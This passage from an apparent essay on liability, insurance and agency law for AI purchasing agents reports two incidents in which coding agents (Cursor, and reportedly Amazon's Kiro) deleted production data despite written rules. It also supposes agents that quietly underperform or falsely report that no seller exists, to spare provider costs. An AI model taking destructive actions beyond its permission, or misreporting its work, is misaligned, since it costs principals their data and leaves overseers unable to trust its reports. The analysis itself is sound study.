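Cursor, the provider, had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and Crane's own project rules included similar instructions. The agent deleted the volume anyway. A block in the software would have been more reliable than a written rule, but it would be hard to build, because Cursor's agent can send requests to thousands of outside services and Cursor would have to recognise the few requests that destroy something. Asking the user to approve every request would be simpler, but would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

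Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May, a week after the incident, that the same delay now applied to both. This one change protected every customer. Railway also had reason to know about the gap, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent.

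So Railway, the company that could most cheaply have prevented the loss, was neither the principal nor the provider. The superior risk bearer theory can handle this by comparing the parties to one contract at a time. Between PocketOS and Railway, Railway could clearly have prevented the loss at lower cost. The comparison between PocketOS and Cursor is much closer, since an outside backup was cheap but Cursor knew far more about how its agent was likely to misbehave. The incident also supports the view that limits work best in the system that carries out an agent's request. But PocketOS could only use the limits that Railway offered and explained, which weakens the case for blaming a principal who didn't set one.

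No reported outside change, such as a flood, a price rise or a new rule, caused the credential mismatch. If the agent had stopped and asked for help, resolving it would probably have taken someone a few minutes. Nearly all of the loss came from the agent's response. The incident is relevant to the machine-parts firm mainly because a closed factory, like a mismatched credential, prevents an agent from finishing its task in the expected way.

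### Amazon's "user error"

The other incident was a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service that Amazon's cloud customers use. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, summarising a Financial Times story for Reuters, report that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. Someone had given a role too much access, which Amazon said could have caused the same problem with any tool or with a person typing commands. It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied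 the report that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

Amazon was both the principal and the provider, so it never had to be decided which of them should pay. The label "user error" still matters for Amazon's customers. If another company's engineers had given Kiro too much access with the same result, the label would imply that the company should bear its own loss. Amazon has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it sells Kiro.

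Amazon is right that tighter access would have prevented a deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it, but the tool may still have mattered. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful engineer with too much access would wrongly delete an environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent would do so once in 500. If each deletion costs $50,000, the expected cost of the access mistake is $5 per task with the engineer and $100 with the agent. The company controls the access, but the provider strongly influences the expected cost of an access mistake.

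Each side also had a cheap precaution available. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action, and that users configure what it may do. After the incident, Amazon added mandatory peer review, in which a second engineer must approve access to live systems. A 15-minute review by a $120-an-hour engineer costs $30. If the expected loss is $100, the review is worth paying for when the reviewer catches more than 30% of the bad deletions.

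Principals don't always take precautions like this, even when they know the danger. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. A provider that knows its customers behave this way can prevent some losses at almost no cost to itself by choosing safe default settings.

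The public accounts of this incident also mention no outside change, and neither Amazon nor the Reuters report identifies the problem Kiro was trying to solve. Both incidents are therefore evidence about preventing an agent's errors. They give some support to making providers responsible for defaults and warnings, and principals responsible for backups and access, but they can't show who should pay when a flood raises the price of parts.

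### What insurers exclude

For years, most business insurance covered AI losses by accident, because the policies didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the hacking losses that insurers ended up covering twenty years ago. Insurers then excluded hacking from general policies and sold separate cover for it, and Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI.

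Many US insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, the Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition includes any trained model that can produce text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The other two remove only part of that cover.

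An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Insurers that get permission may not use them immediately, but Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that an insurer that has filed an exclusion can add it when a policy is renewed, perhaps leaving the customer little time to find a replacement. Some insurers instead cap what they pay for AI losses or require customers to disclose how they use and supervise AI. In one broker's example, quoted in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a $5 million policy might pay no more than $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

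These exclusions would make little difference to the machine-parts firm. General liability insurance pays when a company injures someone else or damages their property, so it would not have covered the firm's $30,000 overpayment even without them.

Cyber insurance comes somewhat closer, since it can cover a company's own losses when its systems fail. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal in August, drew on interviews with eight executives and analysts. It found that most insurers were explaining how their existing policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss by using access that its principal deliberately gave it. Some insurers were discussing an exclusion for agents that act as designed but make a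 costly decision. An agent that is free to choose any price and pays $80,000 after a flood would fit that description.

### What insurers offer

Separate policies for AI losses also became easier to find. Armilla, which arranges insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, publishes some of the clearest limits in *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. Cowbell sells a cyber policy that expressly covers AI incidents. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes coverage that other insurers can add to their own policies for smaller companies.

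| Policy | Published limit | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million per insured company, $5 million per model | Claims by others over AI errors, including an agent's wrong decisions or failure to escalate |
| Cowbell Prime One | $10 million | Cyber losses, including AI incidents, for companies with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| HSB AI Liability | Partner insurers may approve up to $100,000 themselves | Claims by others for injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury |

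In November 2026, Cowbell added a separate AI agent policy for small and medium-sized businesses. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the policy as covering situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out.

Insurers often want to inspect an agent before they cover it. ElevenLabs, which provides voice agents for customer service and sales, obtained insurance after its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests were part of a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines standards, audits and liability cover. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that the same principle applies to cars, which are crash-tested by independent bodies rather than by manufacturers such as Toyota. Armilla (2026) also includes an independent certification of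 the AI system with each policy.

An insurer that tests agents can price cover more accurately and gives the provider a reason to fix problems. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, goes further. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in October that the startup had raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A company like this would combine the two roles in Posner and Rosenfield's test, prevention and insurance, without being a party to the original task.

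Most of this cover is liability insurance, which pays only when somebody else has a valid claim against the policyholder. In an illustration from Armilla, similar to the machine-parts example, a procurement company's agent places clients' orders with the wrong suppliers, the clients claim their extra costs from the company, and the policy pays. The clients are protected because the company owes them money. If a provider's contract excludes all liability for bad orders, its liability policy pays nothing for them, however high the limit.

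In the illustration, the policy also pays only if the agent's accuracy falls below a set level, so one bad order might not be enough. At the product's launch, Armilla's cover likewise paid only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed worse than initially expected. A flood wouldn't meet such a condition, because an agent can place every order correctly and still face a price of $80,000. The new policies mostly fill a gap in cover for errors. The natural cover for the flood loss is ordinary insurance against a supplier's shutdown, which the firm that needs the parts would normally buy.

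### One flood and one flaw

Insurers worry most about a single fault that affects many customers. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line. A person who missed one defect would cause one claim, but the system could pass an entire defective batch and cause thousands. According to Claims Journal, some insurers were discussing an exclusion for cases where one model or platform contributes to losses at many companies at once.

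With separate floods, the provider in the earlier example could expect to pay about $6 million a year on its 10,000 orders, with a standard deviation of about $420,000. If the only risk were instead a faulty update, with a 2% chance each year of costing every customer $30,000 per order, the average would still be $6 million a year. But the provider would pay nothing in most years and $300 million in a bad year. The standard deviation would be $42 million, a hundred times as much.

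Most real risks fall between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of orders, *σ* the standard deviation for a single order (about $4,200 here), and *ρ* the correlation between the losses on any two orders. A correlation of zero means that the losses are unrelated, and a correlation of one means that they always happen together. The standard deviation of the average loss per order is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

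Pooling 10,000 orders reduces the figure from $4,200 to $42 with no correlation, but only to about $422 with a correlation of 0.01. At that correlation, pooling a million orders would lower it by about another $2, because adding customers doesn't reduce the risk they share.

Correlation also makes cover expensive, because someone has to keep enough money available for a bad year. If setting money aside costs 5% of the amount each year, a $7 million fund for separate floods adds $35 per order to the $600 average loss. A $300 million fund for the faulty update adds $1,500, bringing the cost of cover to $2,100 per order.

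The provider can therefore pool losses from unrelated floods fairly well. But it is a poor insurer against flaws its customers share, because an update that goes to every customer can introduce a flaw as well as fix one. An outside insurer that covers users of many models is better diversified than any single provider, though its advantage is smaller if most agents run on models from a few companies.

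Armilla's limit of $5 million per model seems to reflect this concern. It prevents one bad model from using up a policyholder's full $25 million, but if 200 policyholders relied on the same model, the insurer could still owe $1 billion.

A careful provider can reduce the correlation itself. If it first releases an update to 1% of customers and catches a fault there, the fault affects at most about 100 of the year's orders and costs up to $3 million instead of $300 million. This works less well for a weakness that shows up only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a flood closes a factory that supplies 300 customers, and all their agents turn to the same remaining seller on the same morning. The agents could push up the price for one another without any of them making an obvious mistake. Their common design would then have worsened a loss that the flood started.

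If no insurer will cover a common flaw, the two halves of the superior risk bearer theory conflict. Leaving each customer with a $30,000 loss spreads the $300 million widely, and many firms could absorb their share, but it weakens the provider's reason to test its updates. Charging the provider gives it the right incentive until the bill exceeds its assets, after which the customers bear the rest. Capping the provider's liability, perhaps at $10 million backed by insurance, would probably work better than either extreme, because it keeps some pressure on the provider without relying on money it doesn't have.

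### Mistaken purchases and unwanted ones

Contracts between providers and customers can show who accepts which risks. A purchasing agent can make mistaken purchases or unwanted ones. If the agent orders 5,000 parts after the firm asked for 500, the purchase is mistaken, and the provider is better placed to find and correct the cause. If the agent orders what the firm asked for, and a flood or a lost customer then makes the order a bad idea, the purchase is unwanted, and usually only the firm can tell that it no longer wants the parts. A contract that assigned each loss to the party that could prevent or insure it at lower cost would therefore tend to make the provider pay for mistaken purchases and the firm pay for unwanted ones.

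Some providers that sell to businesses accept part of the risk of errors. According to Armilla, a company called MKIII gave lenders a warranty on the accuracy of its loan model and insured the warranty through Armilla. The chief executive of Private AI, whose software removes personal details from data, says that a similar warranty helped it deal with large enterprises. Both warranties cover how well a system performs, but not a customer's losses when the market changes. This is roughly the division of risk that the parties' costs would suggest.

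Amazon's public position on Kiro places more responsibility on the customer, who has to configure what the agent may do. That is reasonable for access, which the customer controls. It is harder to justify for the agent's tendency to delete things once it has access, because Amazon can test for that more cheaply than the customer can.

Bargaining power may explain some of these differences. Armilla reports that enterprise buyers now ask AI vendors for proof of insurance. It sells that insurance, so it has a reason to emphasise the demand, but a large buyer can clearly make such requests in a way that a person booking a holiday can't. Preventing a wrong order costs a provider about the same whether the customer is a bank or a shopper, so if only the bank gets a warranty, the cost of prevention can't be the reason.

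Writing and checking a warranty of an agent's accuracy might cost too much for a small sale. Suppose it costs $5,000 to agree on a measure of accuracy and test the agent against it. That is 0.5% of a $1 million contract but 25 times the price of a $200 annual subscription, so a provider could reasonably refuse to do this for each shopper. It would have much less reason to refuse a refund for an obviously mistaken order, since it can compare the instruction with the purchase in its own records. A standard term that made consumers pay for mistaken and unwanted purchases alike would seem to reflect bargaining power, or customers not reading the terms, more than an attempt to assign each risk to the party that can bear it at lower cost.

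Vague contract terms can lead to disputes over who pays. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report in which AIUC predicts that when an agent causes harm, businesses will blame the developer and developers will blame the way the business set it up. PocketOS and Railway argued similarly over the token. The company using the agent may also be liable to outsiders. Chubb, an insurer, warns that claimants may treat an AI system like an authorised representative of the company that relied on it, even where the vendor contributed to the failure. A contract that says who pays for which kind of bad purchase could avoid some of these disputes at little cost.

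### Monitoring for $20 or a second source for $200

Suppose each side in the machine-parts example can take a precaution, and the chance of a flood is 1% per order, half the earlier figure. The expected loss is then 1% of $30,000, or $300. For $20 an order, the provider can add a feature that gives the firm early warning of trouble at suppliers. Half the time the warning comes soon enough for the firm to buy elsewhere at the old price, so the expected loss falls to $150. For $200 an order, the firm can keep a second supplier on standby, which removes the loss.

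| Precaution | Cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Provider's monitoring | $20 | $150 | $170 |
| Firm's second source | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Both | $220 | $0 | $220 |

The second source prevents more of the loss, but monitoring saves more money overall, $130 compared with $100. Once monitoring is in place, adding a second source would cost $200 to remove a remaining loss that averages $150, so it isn't worth buying. A judge who asked which party could prevent the whole loss would choose the firm and overlook monitoring, which costs less overall.

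Either party might pay for the monitoring. A provider that had to bear the loss would spend $20 on it to save $150. A firm that bore the loss would pay $20 extra for an agent with monitoring if it knew the feature existed and believed it worked. Otherwise, it would buy the second source and waste $30 an order. This is a reason to make the provider responsible for offering the feature and describing it honestly, even if the firm remains responsible for losses from floods.

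The answer also depends on how much the firm stands to lose. If monitoring always halves the loss, a firm whose expected loss is above $360 an order does better with a second source alone. At $400, for example, the total cost is $220 with monitoring and $200 with the second source. Usually only the firm knows when its expected loss is that high.

With monitoring in place, the remaining $150 is the average loss per order from a 0.5% chance of losing $30,000. At these prices, neither party has a further precaution worth taking, so the remaining question is who can bear the risk most cheaply. A small workshop might pay much more than $150 an order to avoid the risk. If it would pay more than $200, it should buy the second source after all, unless someone offers insurance for less.

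The provider might be able to insure these losses. With 10,000 orders, it would expect about 50 losses a year, costing $1.5 million in total, with a standard deviation of about $210,000 if the floods are unrelated. At $175 an order it would collect $1.75 million, and a modest reserve would cover most bad years. A fault in the monitoring would remove the protection from every customer at once and raise the expected cost to $3 million for the year, but that would still be manageable because floods would strike only some customers. A fault that made the agent overpay on all 10,000 orders would be far more expensive, and the $175 price doesn't include that risk.

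## Who pays and who decides: when an AI agent may deviate

Suppose the provider has sold the machine-parts firm full cover against floods, so both know in advance who will pay if a flood raises the price. A flood comes, and the last seller asks $80,000. The agent still has to decide what to do, and it can't tell from the insurance terms whether the firm wants the parts at that price.

The law of excuse doesn't settle whether an AI agent may deviate, either. A court that excuses a human trader releases him from a duty, so he can stop looking for parts and the buyer can decide what to do with its own money. But an AI agent that pays $80,000 makes a new choice for the firm and spends the firm's money. Excuse is at most a useful comparison for an agent that gives up on its task.

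Giving up also departs from the instruction. The firm asked for 500 parts by 1 March for at most $50,000, and after the flood no purchase meets all three terms. The agent can buy 312 parts at $160 each and stay within the limit, buy all 500 and exceed it, or wait for the factory to reopen and miss the date. Since every option deviates from the instruction, the agent needs a way to work out which term the firm would give up first.

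Courts have long treated paying and deciding as separate matters. *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 1995) discusses *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), an English case in which the brewers who owned a beer-house allowed their manager to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters. He also bought cigars and Bovril on credit, from a seller who dealt with him alone and had no way of knowing about the brewers' orders. The court made the brewers pay the seller £22 12s. 6d. for the forbidden goods, but that didn't mean the manager had been entitled to buy them. In the *Carbon County* coal case, by contrast, the utility had to pay damages but could still stop taking the coal.

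### Who should make the choice

The party that bears the loss should be the one to decide only if it also gets the benefit. A party spending its own money has reason to be careful with it, but a provider that covers the extra $30,000 gets no use from the parts, so it would choose badly for the firm. In traditional agency law, the principal both carries the risks and keeps control. Rasmusen quotes the legal scholar Roscoe Steffen, who wrote that an agent is not entitled to the gains of the enterprise, "nor is he expected to carry the risks".

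The decision could instead go to whoever has the best information. The firm knows what the parts are worth to it, while the agent may be the first to learn that the factory has closed and that only one seller has stock. But information is easy to share, so if the agent can send the firm the new price, the firm can decide with both sets of facts.

A stricter view is that the instruction stands until the principal changes it. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions. Following this rule lets the firm plan its spending and prevents the agent from justifying its own exceptions. Similarly, in contract law, an express term takes priority over a comparison of the parties' costs. The obvious objection is that whoever wrote the $50,000 limit probably wasn't thinking about a flood.

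Under all of these views, the agent should ask the firm if the firm bears the loss, knows the value of the parts and answers messages. The views lead to different advice when the provider pays for overruns or when nobody at the firm answers.

### Reading an instruction after the facts change

Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, and the law expects them to use some judgment in interpreting those instructions. Section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), which Rasmusen quotes, authorises an agent to do only what he can reasonably infer the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated and "the facts as he knows or should know them at the time he ...". Under the later *Restatement*, the agent's authority also depends on what he reasonably believes when he acts, and not only on what the principal wanted when giving the instruction.

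Interpreting an order in light of new facts is different from ignoring it. If the firm had written "get 500 parts, they should cost about $50,000", the figure would look like a forecast, and a human buyer might reasonably infer that the firm would pay $52,000 if prices had risen a little. "At most $50,000" is harder to read as a forecast. A buyer who learns of the flood has good reason to think the firm's forecast was wrong, but little reason to think the firm no longer cares about its limit.

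An agent can lose authority through a change in circumstances more easily than gain it. A human buyer loses his authority to buy parts once he should realise that the firm no longer wants them, but no equally simple rule raises his spending limit when the parts become more valuable or more expensive. This difference makes some sense because a phone call can often correct a mistaken pause, whereas a completed purchase may be final. It makes less sense when the last parts are about to sell, since the firm may then lose the chance to buy them if the agent pauses.

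In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies these rules to AI agents. His example is an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent has to exercise discretion. Kolt describes how agent and principal work out the agent's authority through repeated interpretation and interaction, and he expects the same with AI agents. A simple rule against illegal conduct would help, but he thinks AI agents will probably need subtler rules of interpretation too.

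He also explains why an honest agent can get this wrong. The law recognises that an agent may read an instruction from a different perspective than the principal's. Sometimes a principal leaves an instruction vague on purpose, because the agent has better training or because nobody could list every contingency in advance. An AI purchasing agent would then have to work out whether the vagueness was deliberate or an oversight. The duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit, forbids exploiting the gap for the provider's advantage, but a perfectly loyal agent may still not know whether the firm would rather have expensive parts or none.

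*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a shopper who sends an agent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after bird flu has raised egg prices. The shopper probably wants the best price, but the agent has to weigh a high price against coming back without a staple food. If the shopper set no limit, buying the eggs is defensible. A human assistant would probably pay an extra two dollars without asking, but call before paying an extra twenty.

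### When the principal can't be reached

Older cases about ships and perishable goods dealt with agents who could not contact the owner. In one, Justice Story imagined a ship carrying cargo to be sold at its destination. A storm disables the ship, it puts into another port for repairs, and the whole cargo will rot before reaching the destination. He thought the supercargo, the owner's representative on board, could sell the goods at that port as an "agent from necessity". The sale would bind the owner if the supercargo acted in good faith and with reasonable discretion.

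The American Law Institute turned this idea into a general rule in section 47 of its first *Restatement* of agency law. Stearns (1934), in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria*, quotes the rule in full. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the agent gains extra authority if:

- an unforeseen situation arises after the principal gives the authorization, and the terms of the authorization don't provide for it;
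- it is impracticable for the agent to communicate with the principal; and
- the agent reasonably believes the action necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

The Supreme Court of Rhode Island, under Chief Justice Stearns, upheld a $225 award to a lawyer whom a mutual-benefit society had refused to pay. The society's president had sued four of its other officers, and a court order stopped them from holding a meeting, so the society could not authorise its own defence. The officers hired the lawyer themselves. The court held that in the emergency they had implied authority to protect the society.

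Some laws let an agent break an express order. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions*, which dates from 1872, lets an agent disobey when doing so is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The Indian Contract Act's *Agent's authority in an emergency* lets an agent do what a person of ordinary prudence would do to protect their own interests from loss. In one of its illustrations, an agent in Calcutta with directions to send provisions immediately to Cuttack may sell them in Calcutta if they would spoil on the way.

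The choice of rule matters a good deal for the machine parts. Under section 47, the firm could argue that its authorization did provide for high prices, by setting a maximum. A possible reply is that the maximum was meant for ordinary price changes, much as Posner's fixed price covers market movements but not blight. California's rule avoids that dispute but requires the purchase to be clearly in the firm's interest, and a 60% chance that it is hardly seems clear. The Indian rule is meant to protect the principal from loss, so it fits a firm that will owe its customers damages without the parts better than one that will only miss a profit.

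All three rules are easier to satisfy when goods are rotting. Everyone can see that a cargo of spoiled food is worth less than its price in Calcutta, so the agent doesn't need to know much about the owner's plans. The value of a purchase, however, depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. The owner of a rotting cargo also has little left to lose, while the firm still has its $80,000.

Modern communication makes these emergencies rarer but doesn't eliminate them. An AI agent can send a message in a second but may wait all night for someone at the firm to read it. The agent should then check whether waiting until morning would cause a loss. If the seller has plenty of stock, there is no emergency, however long the firm takes to reply.

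Whether a human agent's deviation was justified can also determine who pays. In *Lippmann v. Brown*, selling agents had sold a shipment of oranges and wanted the owner to cover the loss on the sale. The owner argued that they couldn't recover it because they had disobeyed his instructions. The court accepted that such agents must generally obey, but it quoted an earlier decision under which an emergency may justify them in assuming extraordinary powers. In a simpler example from *AI Agents and the Law*, with no emergency, an assistant authorised to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50 if the overspending was unauthorised.

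That threat discourages careless spending, but it could also make a sensible human agent too timid. If he pays the extra cost whenever he breaks a limit and gains nothing when the principal benefits, he'll let the cargo rot. An emergency rule solves this by protecting him when he deviates reasonably. An AI agent has no money to lose, so its training and the provider's incentives have to keep it from being careless or too timid.

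### What it is worth to ask

Some invented figures show how much asking can be worth. After the flood, the agent doesn't know how badly the firm needs the parts. They are worth $100,000 to the firm with probability 0.6 and $60,000 with probability 0.4. Buying at $80,000 therefore gains $20,000 or loses $20,000:

0.6 × $20,000 − 0.4 × $20,000 = $4,000 on average

Stopping yields nothing. If the agent asks, someone at the firm has to check its orders and stock, which costs $500. The firm then approves the purchase only when the parts are worth $100,000:

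0.6 × $20,000 − $500 = $11,500 on average

Asking is $7,500 better than buying at once. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the purchase when the parts are worth only $60,000.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the parts are worth $100,000. Asking is better than buying when the expected loss from a $20,000 mistake is more than $500, which is true if *p* is below 97.5%. Asking is better than stopping if *p* is above 2.5%. With these stakes, an agent should buy or stop without asking only if it is almost certain what the firm would say.

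The agent's confidence therefore matters as much as its estimate. An agent that wrongly believed *p* was 99% would buy immediately, and the firm would do $7,500 worse on average than if the agent had asked. Tomašev and colleagues report that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Kolt discusses a proposal to train "humble" agents, which remain uncertain about what their principals want and so are more likely to ask. In the parts example, a humble agent could estimate the value poorly and still ask, as long as it recognised that it didn't know the value.

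Kolt adds that asking has a cost and can defeat the purpose of delegating. Suppose the firm places 1,000 orders a year and 2% run into serious trouble. If the agent asks only about those 20 orders, it costs the firm $10,000 a year in staff time. If it asks about every order, the cost rises to $500,000, and employees would probably start approving requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an agent normally carries out acceptable instructions but stops to challenge or check one when the context makes it ambiguous. They would set stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as financial trades.

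The firm may also lose the chance to buy the parts while the agent waits for an answer. Asking is still better than buying now if the chance of losing the stock is below 62.5%. This threshold is high because the firm gains little on average from an uninformed purchase. If the parts were worth $100,000 with probability 0.9, buying now would yield $16,000, and asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the stock was below about 8%.

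### If nobody answers

Now suppose the seller will have no stock by morning and nobody at the firm answers. Buying yields $4,000 on average and stopping yields nothing, so buying has the higher expected value, but the express limit of $50,000 forbids it.

Even if the limit isn't absolute, the agent has reason to stop. Buying is only worthwhile if *p* is above 50%, and the agent's 60% is an estimate. If the true figure is 45%, buying loses $2,000 on average. There is also a selection effect, because an agent that breaks the limit only when its estimate is high will do so most often when that estimate is too high. Even if the estimate were accurate, the firm would have a 40% chance of losing $20,000, and a small workshop might well refuse that gamble for an average gain of $4,000.

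But always stopping can be expensive when the need to buy is obvious. If the agent can see a signed contract under which the firm will owe a customer $200,000 without the parts, few owners would want it to save $30,000 by not buying them. California's rule would probably let a human agent buy in that case. The argument for a similar exception for AI agents is weaker for now, because an AI agent can't be made to pay for a bad judgment and an error in its reasoning may recur across thousands of customers. A firm that wants the exception can write it into the instruction.

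The agent may also be able to keep the choice open. Suppose the seller will hold the parts until noon for a non-refundable $2,000. The agent can then ask in the morning, and the average result is $12,000 − $2,000 − $500 = $9,500, which is much better than buying or stopping. The fee is well within the $50,000 limit. Kolt notes that an agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, and a short hold on the goods plausibly qualifies. In Open Casebook's simpler example of incidental authority, someone hired to buy rare books may sign the purchase agreement.

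The firm could avoid most of the difficulty by setting the agent's limit at the most that the parts are worth to the firm. A limit based on the expected price is nearly useless after a flood. With a limit based on value, the agent will buy at $80,000 when the parts are worth $100,000 and stop when they are worth $60,000. The average gain is $12,000, and nobody has to answer a message. But an agent allowed to spend $100,000 might not look very hard for a lower price. Setting two limits would help. The agent would have to ask before exceeding the lower one, and the higher one would apply only if nobody answered.

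### How payment changes the agent's choice

Any payment arrangement can distort the decision if the agent acts in the provider's interest. Suppose the provider pays for everything above $50,000. Buying the parts would then cost the provider $30,000, and stopping would cost it nothing. An agent trained to keep the provider's costs down would stop every time, even when the parts were worth $100,000. It might do this without openly disobeying, for example by searching less thoroughly or reporting that no suitable seller exists.

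Letting the firm decide doesn't solve this while the provider is paying. The firm pays only $50,000 for parts worth at least $60,000, so it will always say yes. When the parts are worth $60,000, it gains $10,000 and the provider loses $30,000.

Rewarding only completed tasks has the opposite effect. If the provider earns its $20 fee only when the parts arrive, it is sure of $20 when the agent buys at once, but earns $12 on average when the agent asks first, because there is a 40% chance that the answer is no. The agent will therefore buy at any price and avoid asking if it can. Training can create the same incentive without a fee, by giving a high score to delivered orders and a low score to orders the agent rightly abandoned.

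| Who pays above $50,000 | How the choice is made | Firm's average result | Provider's average result | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Agent asks, firm decides | +$11,500 | $0 | +$11,500 |
| Firm | Agent seeks completion only | +$4,000 | $0 | +$4,000 |
| Provider | Agent avoids cost to the provider | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Provider | Agent asks, firm decides | +$33,500 | −$30,000 | +$3,500 |

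The table leaves out the provider's fees. The firm prefers the last arrangement, but only because someone else pays for the loss. It would have to pay a higher fee for that protection, and the combined result is $8,000 worse than if the firm bore the loss and made the decision.

A human trader who had promised the parts for $50,000 would have better incentives, because he would also owe damages if he didn't deliver. When the parts are worth $100,000, he would owe $50,000 in damages, so he pays the extra $30,000 and delivers. When they are worth $60,000, he would owe only $10,000, so he pays the damages and doesn't buy. He makes the right decision in each case, as Sykes's model of a producer and a buyer predicts. But he has to know what the parts are worth. If he doesn't, his expected damages are $34,000, more than the extra $30,000, so he buys every time.

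A provider could make the same promise. It would then have good reason to ask the firm about its needs, and with the $500 question its average cost per flood would be $22,500. At a 2% chance of a flood, it would need to charge at least $450 an order to cover that cost. Most firms would probably prefer to pay a flat fee, bear the loss themselves and have an agent that asks. The provider then earns the same whatever the firm answers, so it has no financial reason to avoid the question.

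### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers have begun to publish rules on these choices. In September 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for agents that act in the world. The *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the permitted actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. It should also prefer reversible actions, minimise and disclose irreversible ones, and cause as little disruption as it can. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, don't mention changing either principle.

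In the parts example, the cost principle gives nearly the same result as the view that the instruction stands. The firm agreed to spend $50,000, not $80,000, so the agent shouldn't buy. The word "implicitly" leaves a little room for exceptions, perhaps for a firm that has approved every similar overrun in the past year. The summary in the release notes contains no emergency exception like California's. The preference for reversible steps supports paying $2,000 to hold the stock, since the most the firm can lose is the fee.

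OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects a model doing agentic work to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The agent can choose a delivery company without asking, because almost any assumption about the firm leads to a similar choice. It should ask before spending another $30,000, because that decision depends almost entirely on what the firm wants the parts for.

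That guidance concerns misunderstood goals and third parties who mislead the model. OpenAI treats execution errors, such as giving a wrong dose of medicine, separately. A flood fits none of these categories, since the agent may have understood the order and made no mistake before the price rose. But if the agent carries on as though the firm were now willing to pay more, the outside change has led it to misunderstand the firm's goals.

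According to the release notes for the same October update, a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A message from the firm's own purchasing system raising the limit to $85,000 could reasonably count, but a banner on the seller's website urging customers to order now should not.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, are a long description of the character and values it wants them to have. The company says the document plays a crucial role in training but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should act as a "transparent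 conscientious objector".

So an agent following this passage couldn't buy 312 parts and report the order as complete. OpenAI's cost principle covers getting agreement before acting, while Anthropic's passage covers honesty about what the agent hasn't done. A purchasing agent needs both, because one that stayed within its limit but hid its failures could leave the firm without parts on 1 March and with no warning.

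The Anthropic passage also allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining if it judges this prudent. Anthropic was probably thinking of harmful or sensitive requests, where an explanation might cause trouble. Withholding the reason would be a mistake when the reason is a flood. Kolt points out that a human agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. If the agent reports only that it couldn't complete the order, the firm may never learn that $80,000 would have bought the parts. On the figures above, missing that chance costs the firm $12,000 on average.

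Neither company's rule about stopping or asking determines who pays. A provider could train its agent never to exceed a limit and still agree to compensate customers for floods. It could also disclaim liability for all losses while training the agent to use its own judgment.

### How agents have behaved

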